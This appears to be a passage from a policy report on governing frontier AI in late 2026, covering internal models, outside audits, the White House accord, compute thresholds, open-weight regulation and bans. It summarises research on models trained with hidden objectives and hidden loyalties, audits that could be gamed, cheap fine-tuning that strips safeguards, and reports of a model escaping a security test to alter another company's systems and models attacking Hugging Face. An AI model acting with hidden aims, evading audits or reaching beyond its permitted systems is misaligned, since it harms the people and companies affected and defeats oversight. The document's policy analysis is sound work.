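Ending exclusive access is also risky, since a system that could help somebody resist a coup might also help a terrorist. The paper proposes sharing the strongest systems among several institutions that can check one another, but not with the public. Other people think AI systems with their own aims are a greater threat than people who use AI to seize power. The two dangers could make each other worse, because someone plotting a coup would have to trust AI with weapons and could not let many people supervise it.

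The paper also recommends testing models for hidden loyalties, setting rules for how governments use AI, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Nobody has a credible estimate of how likely such a coup is, but the case for these safeguards doesn't depend on one, because most would also make it harder for an executive to spy on a competitor or an official to spy on a journalist.

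### Why published models understate the gap

A regulator who looks only at products on sale will underestimate the models their makers have. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had finished training three models during or shortly before that period, and had released none of them when METR reported on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training ended in July, August–September and September–October.

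METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, also with much uncertainty. On Anthropic's benchmark index, the speedup was 1.9-fold. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

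Including the unreleased models changes the overall picture of AI progress as well as the exact figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public data could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal data rule that out. Faster progress also makes a head start more valuable. At twice the old rate, a three-month lead represents as much improvement as a six-month lead used to.

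Some of the evidence is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR gave the estimate little weight because people had answered quickly and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The gap may now grow. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described steps Anthropic had taken to slow down. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. It also began waiting 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model to research more capable successors, with an exception for safety work.

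The pause in releases should reduce misuse, but it leaves Anthropic with models that its customers, its critics and most governments can't try. Of the three steps, only the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait limit the company's use of its lead, and Anthropic can end either at any time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would bind his competitors too.

Some people think internal closed models are a more urgent danger than open ones. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that open-weight models are not capable enough to start improving themselves, and that firms behind the frontier lack the computing power to make them do so. The writer, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, wants governments to stop frontier development and leave open weights alone. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders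 have introduced a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

The attack on Hugging Face supports this view, since one of the models responsible was an unreleased OpenAI prototype. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so it would be wrong to assume that companies are careful and hobbyists are reckless.

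Many researchers interviewed for *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* were counting on closed models' lead to give early warning of any loss of control. That lead gives warning only if the companies notice the signs and tell somebody. If a company hides the signs for six months, the open models arrive with nobody prepared. Internal models look more urgent for loss of control and seizures of power, but released models matter more for crime by outsiders, because criminals can use them.

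### Outside audits

An outside auditor tests a company's models and safety controls and reports to someone who can act on the findings. METR's work on Anthropic shows that this can catch errors. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of a company risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-driven research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that was poor evidence because of its small sample and framing. In November, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

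The November review also shows the limits of an audit by invitation. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. This is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or avoids embarrassment. A regulator could tell the difference if auditors had to send it the full report. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena METR's full report.

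Auditors may also lack independence. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, charges that the likely auditors have financial and personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. Its criticism of Anthropic is decent evidence that Anthropic did not control it in these cases. Still, Anthropic chose METR and could choose someone else next time, so a regulator would do better to assign auditors itself and pay them from a levy on developers.

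What auditors find also depends on how much they can see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams given the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could use the model only as a customer would, failed. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty therefore needs access to the weights and data, and even that may not be enough if whoever planted it has altered the records. METR acknowledged that the methods it used in its pilot review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), would not have withstood a developer trying to game them.

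In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to closer scrutiny by "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They have since started, and could see a model before anyone decides whether to release it, while a yearly audit might come only after that decision. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may become reluctant to accuse them, and unless a law prevents it, the company can ask the evaluators to leave.

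### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: technical controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives information from the other three.

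The White House announced dates for these commitments after a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for controls that monitor whether models enter other systems unexpectedly |
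| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The announced dates don't include one for completing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet seen a model.

The accord's main strength as a check on companies that keep closed models is that it covers internal models as well as products. But it is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors who test different things. The signatories are also to meet regularly to set standards, which lets them help decide what they will be audited against.

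Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to this kind of arrangement two weeks before the accord. Karpf accepted that Amodei might be sincere about the dangers, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. The signatories accepted, however, that the accord's measures might eventually become law. A federal task force created on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days later, around 1 February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

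### Disclosure and whistleblowers

No one can audit an internal model without knowing it exists. Developers could register each new frontier model with the regulator when training ends, listing its measured abilities, who may use it without safeguards, and how much computing power those people may use. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, already makes the largest developers send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but developers assess their own models against that definition.

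A regulator should also see the instructions that shape each version of a model, including versions for staff and government agencies. In May 2025 an unauthorised change to the instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed because the result was absurd, but they might have missed a slight bias in its answers about an election. xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions, which makes similar changes easier to spot but wouldn't reveal a loyalty trained into the weights.

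An employee might see that happen. Whistleblower laws protect employees who report dangers to the authorities, and they work best when staff can report confidentially and the lawyers and investigators involved are cleared to see secret material. SB 53 protects only those employees of frontier developers whose jobs involve assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who found strange examples in the training data would have to rely on more general laws.

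This check also weakens as AI takes over the work. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a few people and a thousand AI agents can train a frontier model, there are few employees left who could blow the whistle. A regulator could require several employees in separate teams to review any change to a model's aims or safeguards, even where an AI system could do the review faster.

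### Fair access and competition

A fair-access duty would require a developer to serve similar customers on similar published terms, much as telephone companies must. The developer would have to give reasons and notice before cutting off a customer, who could appeal to a regulator. This would restrain a company that has become a gatekeeper, as Anthropic did when organisations lobbied it for access to Mythos Preview. It would also stop a developer from refusing customers because they compete with it.

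The duty needs an exception for dangerous customers, and a developer can abuse the exception. A refusal "for safety reasons" is hard to challenge if the reasons are secret. Developers could also favour themselves without refusing anybody. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, so they can do far more with the same model. The duty also has no effect on models the developer doesn't sell. If a company stops releasing its best models, a regulator who wants fair access has to decide which outsiders, such as auditors and critical defenders, should get to use them.

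Competition authorities can block mergers between developers and prohibit exclusive deals that deny rivals chips or customers. But American law doesn't forbid a monopoly that a firm wins with a better product, and cases are slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a court ruled that Google had broken the law in August 2024. That is several times as long as open models would take to catch up with today's best closed ones.

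Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, thinks competition is worth protecting even if every competitor keeps its weights closed (*Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, 2026). He considers several closed developers much less risky than one, and sees open weights as a further protection. He hopes people will use different developers' models to check one another.

The value of having several developers depends on how much harm one bad model can do. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of having a secretly disloyal model. With one developer, there is a 5% chance that every frontier model is disloyal. With three independent developers, that chance falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one has a disloyal model rises to 14%. Three developers are safer than one if the two loyal models can expose or resist the disloyal one, as they might in a coup, but more dangerous if one disloyal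 model is enough to cause a catastrophe. Naam accepts this point and says he would change his mind if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of extinction.

### Public models and computing

A government can also pay for a model that no company controls. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters, along with its training data and code. Ministries and schools can keep using such a model if a foreign supplier or its government cuts off their access to other models. But Apertus was well behind the best models when it was released, so it can serve as a fallback for ordinary work but can't offset the power of a company whose model is the best at hacking.

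Building a public model at the frontier would take much more money, year after year. If the model was too dangerous to publish, the government would also join the companies in holding exclusive power, and might be worse than they are because it already has an army. Giving independent researchers access to publicly funded computers may achieve more for less money. They could audit companies' models, fine-tune open ones for defence and repeat the companies' own tests. Whoever allocates the computers could still deny them to critics, so that decision should be made by a body with its own budget, whose members serve fixed terms.

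### Shared control over the most sensitive uses

Some actions are too dangerous for one person to authorise, such as removing a frontier model's refusals, changing what it is trained to value, or handing a version without safeguards to an intelligence agency. A developer can set up its systems to block these actions until several people approve. The approvers might include a company security officer, an outside evaluator and someone appointed by a court or legislature.

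Suppose an action needs approval from three of five people, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three are willing is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one person decides alone. If each person is also unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that an urgent, legitimate action fails because too few can be reached is also only about 0.9%.

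If a president appoints all five approvers and they do as they are told, the chance goes back to 10%, so who appoints the approvers matters more than how many there are. The approvers also need to understand what they are signing, but people who see a hundred routine requests a week soon stop reading them. The arrangement protects only copies inside the system, so an administrator who can copy the weights to another machine doesn't need anyone's approval.

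### When the state holds the power

Most of these checks give a government more authority over AI companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, Freedom Bunker reports. Truthout worries instead that government-backed pacing could make the frontier companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Both could happen if the companies needed permission from officials who relied on them for expertise.

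The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can pressure a developer. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the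 full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government reasonably argues that a military can't safely rely on a model that its supplier might alter or withdraw in a war, and that voters didn't choose Anthropic to decide how their army fights. But a supplier's refusal is one of the checks that the coup argument is about. If the Pentagon can punish a company for asking for limits, it will find suppliers who don't ask for any. The limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would be more secure in a statute that binds the military whichever model it uses. Congress could then change them openly, and neither a company nor a defence secretary could waive them in a contract.

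A government needs some power to withdraw a dangerous model, even from its own agencies. Amodei proposes letting it block training, internal use or release when the risk is unacceptable, subject to "a defined administrative process", as Hot Air summarises the plan. The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had almost none of the process such a power needs. A better law could include these requirements:

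1. The statute names the official who may issue an order and the danger that official must show. Displeasure with the company's public statements or contract terms doesn't qualify.
2. The company receives the evidence. If some of it is secret, lawyers with security clearance can contest it before a judge.
3. An emergency order takes effect at once but lapses after seven days unless the judge extends it.
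4. The official has to use the narrowest measure that would work, such as disabling one function or suspending suspicious accounts, before withdrawing the whole model.
5. Hospitals and other essential users get notice where possible, and access to an older model where it isn't.
6. The order covers use inside the company and by government agencies, unless the judge approves an exception. Otherwise, a recall would leave the strongest model with the few people best placed to abuse it.
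7. The official publishes the order and the reasons for it, with secret details removed, by a fixed date.

A seven-day limit leaves little time to examine a technical claim, so the judge would need independent experts on call. But if the limit had applied in June, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge within a week or let Anthropic's customers back in, whereas the actual directive lasted 18 days.

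## Writing the rule and enforcing it across borders

A law on releasing models must specify which models it covers, who must obey it, what they must do and who hears appeals. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have already made these choices, and by the end of 2026 the first of these choices was becoming outdated.

### Choosing the trigger

Most existing laws on frontier models begin with a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training, and nobody has to agree first on what counts as dangerous. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

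Anthropic's chief science officer undermined the higher compute threshold on 4 December 2026 by disclosing that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

This can happen because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year, or 36-fold over two years. Suppose a legislature adopts a limit of 10²⁶ operations in December 2024 because it considers models trained with that much computation dangerous. The table applies the limit to three invented models.

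| Model | Training | Operations used | Operations needed for the same ability with 2024 methods | Does the law cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | December 2024 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Birch | December 2026, current methods | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | No |
| Cedar | December 2026, 2024 methods | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The law covers Cedar, which is barely better than a two-year-old model, but misses Birch. Training Birch with the old methods would have taken nearly ten times as many operations as training Cedar. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, Birch would still be well ahead of Cedar.

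Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ would catch all three. But a developer using current methods could now match Alder with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the new limit. If the computation needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the limit loses its effect in about 15 months. Repeated cuts would eventually cover university projects and harmless translation models.

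Anthropic has recommended the lower figure, 10²⁵ FLOPs, since June, according to ITHome's Chinese report on the disclosure, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The company had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains models more efficiently. He also said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation.

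However, the word "most" leaves open the possibility that the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶, as a reply to backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*. The higher limit may therefore still cover the best models while missing the ones just behind them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, for limits that developers would adopt together. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first long phase of training, so it reflects better methods as well as more computing. But it misses what the model learns afterwards. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan found that OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149 on an index of general ability, while GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have restricted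 GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers also split text into tokens in different ways, which makes their losses hard to compare.

A law can instead set its threshold by measured capability, such as success at building exploits. This tracks the danger most closely, but someone must test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies. The law is also only as reliable as the tests, and a developer who wants to stay below the threshold has a reason to test less thoroughly.

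A law could define its scope by distance from the frontier, for example by covering any model within six months of the best one. This would keep the rule up to date automatically, but it would measure a model's rank rather than its danger. If the best score on a hacking test rose from 40 to 80, a model scoring 50 might no longer be covered, even though it was more dangerous than the model that had prompted the law.

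The measures work better in sequence. The law could require developers to notify the regulator of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and of any new model from a company whose earlier model had crossed a danger threshold. The regulator would then test those models and base any restrictions only on the results. The second requirement would cover efficient models like Birch. Substantial further training should also require a new test, since GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at exploiting flaws, even though Z.ai built both on the same base model.

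### Developer, host or business user

The developer knows most about a model and is the only party that can test it before release, so it should carry the main duties. But a developer may be based abroad, and once it publishes the weights, it no longer controls what people do with them.

A hosting company can see unusual traffic, check who its customers are and refuse to serve a particular model. Stout would rely more on the firms that provide access to models, which are useful because regulators can still reach them after a model is published. A business that builds a medical or banking product controls how the model is used there and should answer for that product, but it can't sensibly test for pandemic-virus risks every time it updates a chatbot.

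People who modify a model are harder to classify. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone as the provider of a new model if they modify an existing one significantly. The suggested threshold is a third of the computing used to train the original. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that the most dangerous changes take far less. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own service compromised its safeguards with ten examples and for less than $0.20. A law should therefore define some modifications by their effect. Knowingly distributing a version stripped of its protection against helping with biological weapons could be an offence, however little computing the change took.

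### Appeals that end in time

The evidence justifies requiring three things: testing models with their safeguards removed, giving defenders early access, and delaying or narrowing a release when the danger is great enough. A statute must also set a deadline for each decision. Open-weight models are about half a year behind closed ones, so if a developer takes eight months to win an appeal, its model may be obsolete before it can be published.

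Under the EU's law, a provider whose model the Commission designates as posing systemic risk must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment. American export law offers even less recourse, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary procedures for public comment and judicial review. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that private orders like the June directive can accumulate into a body of rules that nobody debated.

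An independent tribunal with its own technical experts could rule on appeals within 60 days. The weights would stay unpublished in the meantime, because the tribunal could not reverse publication. Businesses that depend on the release should be able to appeal a refusal, and hospitals or software maintainers that need more time should be able to appeal an approval.

### The law in December 2026

The EU has the most developed rules. Developers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and companies that build on them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the other two. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. Developers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect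 the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

The EU also uses a strict definition of open source. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require large commercial users to sign a separate agreement. Kimi K3's licence probably fails because it requires one from large hosts. GLM-5.3's licence probably fails too, because it requires large companies to pass a security review before selling access. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, which has no such terms, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The EU's definition stops companies from claiming the exemption for models that are open in name only, but a developer can also lose the exemption by adding a licence term meant to prevent misuse.

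Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though for an open-weight model such an order can only stop further official distribution.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning they do. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law makes no exception for open weights and doesn't let the state block a release. A company that has trained one model above the compute threshold remains a "frontier developer", but it only has to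 publish release reports for models that are themselves above the threshold. By Kaplan's account, this excludes most of the Claude models of 2026. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's SB 53, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The tougher version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model, even if their own training took far less computing. The governor negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53.

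The federal government has a testing framework, but no statute backs it. It announced a voluntary safety review in August 2026 and has disclosed few details. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, including Chinese ones that American companies use widely. MacCarthy calls the review voluntary in name only for the developers it does cover, because the government could use export controls against a company that refused to take part.

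China's main rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, govern services offered to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules don't apply to organisations that develop models without serving the Chinese public, so they aren't a safety test for weights published abroad. The export licences proposed in October 2026 would come closer to such a test.

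| Rule | What triggers it | Treatment of open weights | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission, for the strictest duties | Lighter duties below systemic risk, the same duties above it | Yes, within the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue for further duties | Same as closed models | No |
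| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Same as closed models | No |
| US federal review | Not public | Apparently excluded | Not under the review itself |
| China's 2023 rules | A service for the public in China | Cover the service, not publication alone | They can stop the service |
| China's draft export controls | Size or world ranking, among other measures | Licence needed, with simpler procedures promised | Yes, if adopted |

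Two abandoned American rules explain some of these choices. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down any model that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Legislators amended it so that this duty covered only copies the developer controlled. The governor objected that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Kaplan's disclosure has made that objection seem more plausible.

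The second was an export rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025. It required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries but excluded published weights, as the forum post *The open-weight paradox* describes. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. This was logical because anyone could already download a better model, but each strong open release reduced the range of closed models the rule covered. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

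### The same tests, different duties

A safety review that excludes open-weight models leaves out the only models that nobody can withdraw after release. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why the decision to publish should exempt version 1.2 from tests it would otherwise undergo.

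Testers should measure an open-weight model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, so that the results stay relevant after release. This answers opponents who say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. That is true of closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning, but the company hosting the model can notice the customer and close the account.

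Amodei also backed equal testing in his reply to the July letter. *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), written by a supporter of open weights, finds that people disagree less about whether open models can be risky than about when the risk justifies a restriction. The July letter, which Microsoft (2026) also published, asks for protections tied to demonstrated harms. This would spare harmless models, but the harm from a dangerous open-weight model would be demonstrated too late.

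Equal rules can still burden open developers more. Companies that run their own models can routinely monitor users as a rule requires, but they can't do so once they have published the model. Reporting incidents is easier, but an open developer may hear of an incident only from the news. The same pass mark is also harder to meet without safeguards, although this reflects a difference in danger and isn't a reason to lower it. Small developers, including many that publish their weights, have less revenue to pay for tests.

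A law can apply the same trigger and the same tests of dangerous ability to every developer, then assign duties according to what each one controls. A closed developer would have to show that its monitoring works and that it can withdraw the model. An open developer would have to test a version of its model with the safeguards removed, warn defenders in advance and publish accurate documentation. The regulator could pay for tests of models from universities and small companies, so that testing fees don't prevent them from publishing.

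congress.wiki has the text of one bill, S. 2938, that takes the equal approach by counting an open-source release as a form of deployment. A June 2026 draft from two members of the House, the Great American AI Act, would use size instead. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would bind developers of the most powerful models that have revenue above $500 million. They would need a licensed auditor's inspection every six months and could face fines of $1 million per violation per day. A revenue test spares start-ups, but it also spares a small company with a very dangerous model.

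The draft would give CAISI a statutory basis. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* puts CAISI's budget at $100 million a year. In exchange, for three years states could not regulate how companies develop frontier models. That would relieve companies of conflicting state rules, but if the federal law's trigger went out of date, no state could fix it. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad limits on state law.

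### What a ban could reach

The United States can order Hugging Face to take down a model and forbid Amazon, Google and Microsoft to run it. It can also fine American companies that use the model and refuse to buy products that contain it. But it can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded or order a Chinese developer to stop publishing, and criminals will ignore a ban on using the model.

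MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who concludes that a ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and replies that governments ban many things that some people still obtain. Driving a model onto the dark web would make it much less convenient.

Both points can be right, because the value of a ban depends on which attackers do the damage. Suppose 90% of the people who would misuse a model are casual offenders who give up when the main websites remove it, but they account for only 30% of the harm. A ban prevents that 30%, but the skilled 10% carry on and every law-abiding defender loses the model. A ban might therefore prevent most of the harm from synthetic sexual images, which take little skill to make, but it would do far less against a professional ransomware gang.

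Banning specific models may bring much of the benefit of a blanket ban on Chinese ones. The White House prefers this approach, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Officials can base a ban on the model's test results, but they would still have to decide whether it covers fine-tuned versions, and a popular model may have thousands of them.

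Closed models are easier to shut down than open ones. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that a House bill proposed after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. This power would cover models on a developer's servers and large hosts, but not a model on somebody's own computer.

### Public contracts and an American alternative

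The government has the most control over its own purchases. In June 2025, members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using models from companies linked to China and other adversaries unless an exception applied, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*. An order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek's models from civilian agencies.

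On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, went further and proposed banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and the sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. Their report makes 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, including one to stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on such models. The chairs did not propose barring every private company from using them.

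Their investigation found that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anyone drafting a contract ban would have to decide whether Composer 2 counts as Chinese. Counting it would require contractors to trace the origins of every model they use, while exempting it would mean a supplier could escape the ban by fine-tuning a Chinese model and renaming it.

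Country of origin is also a poor stand-in for danger. Power station operators have good reason to be careful about hidden flaws in a model or Chinese legal pressure on its developer. But an origin rule would exclude a harmless Chinese translation model and admit an American model that could help with a cyberattack. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report vague about the specific risks, and notes that DoorDash already treats model output as untrusted and checks model files for tampering. A rule could require infrastructure operators to take those precautions with every model.

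Uren prefers a different recommendation, a national programme to build American open-weight models. The report proposes that it combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Such access would amount to permitted distillation, so closed developers would have to agree or be paid. There is demand for open-weight models. In August, they received 60% of American token requests on the marketplace OpenRouter, and the report found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) supports such a programme on safety grounds, arguing that if the United States doesn't develop safer open-weight models, developers everywhere will build on Chinese ones.

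The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is a milder version. It would have the Commerce Department study what keeps people from adopting American open models and publish comparisons with models from foreign adversaries, covering cost, abilities and safeguards against misuse. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The bill's summary includes no ban and no duty to test American models before release. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, published in China's state-run Global Times, called the bill a double standard because only foreign models would get regular public risk reports. Testing American open models in the same way would answer that complaint and give buyers more useful information.

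### Free speech

An American law against publishing weights would also face a First Amendment challenge. In a similar dispute in the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get an export licence before publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, treating the code as speech. The court withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the question was never fully settled.

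Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is, because no one can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. But researchers publish weights to share their findings, and other researchers study them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

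The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to make a ban last, and carry the burden of proof. Those requirements suit a rule on weights reasonably well, because a quick decision also stops a temporary restriction from outlasting its purpose. The burden of proof would be difficult for a regulator to meet, since it is easier to show through tests that a model is dangerous than to show how much harm its release would cause.

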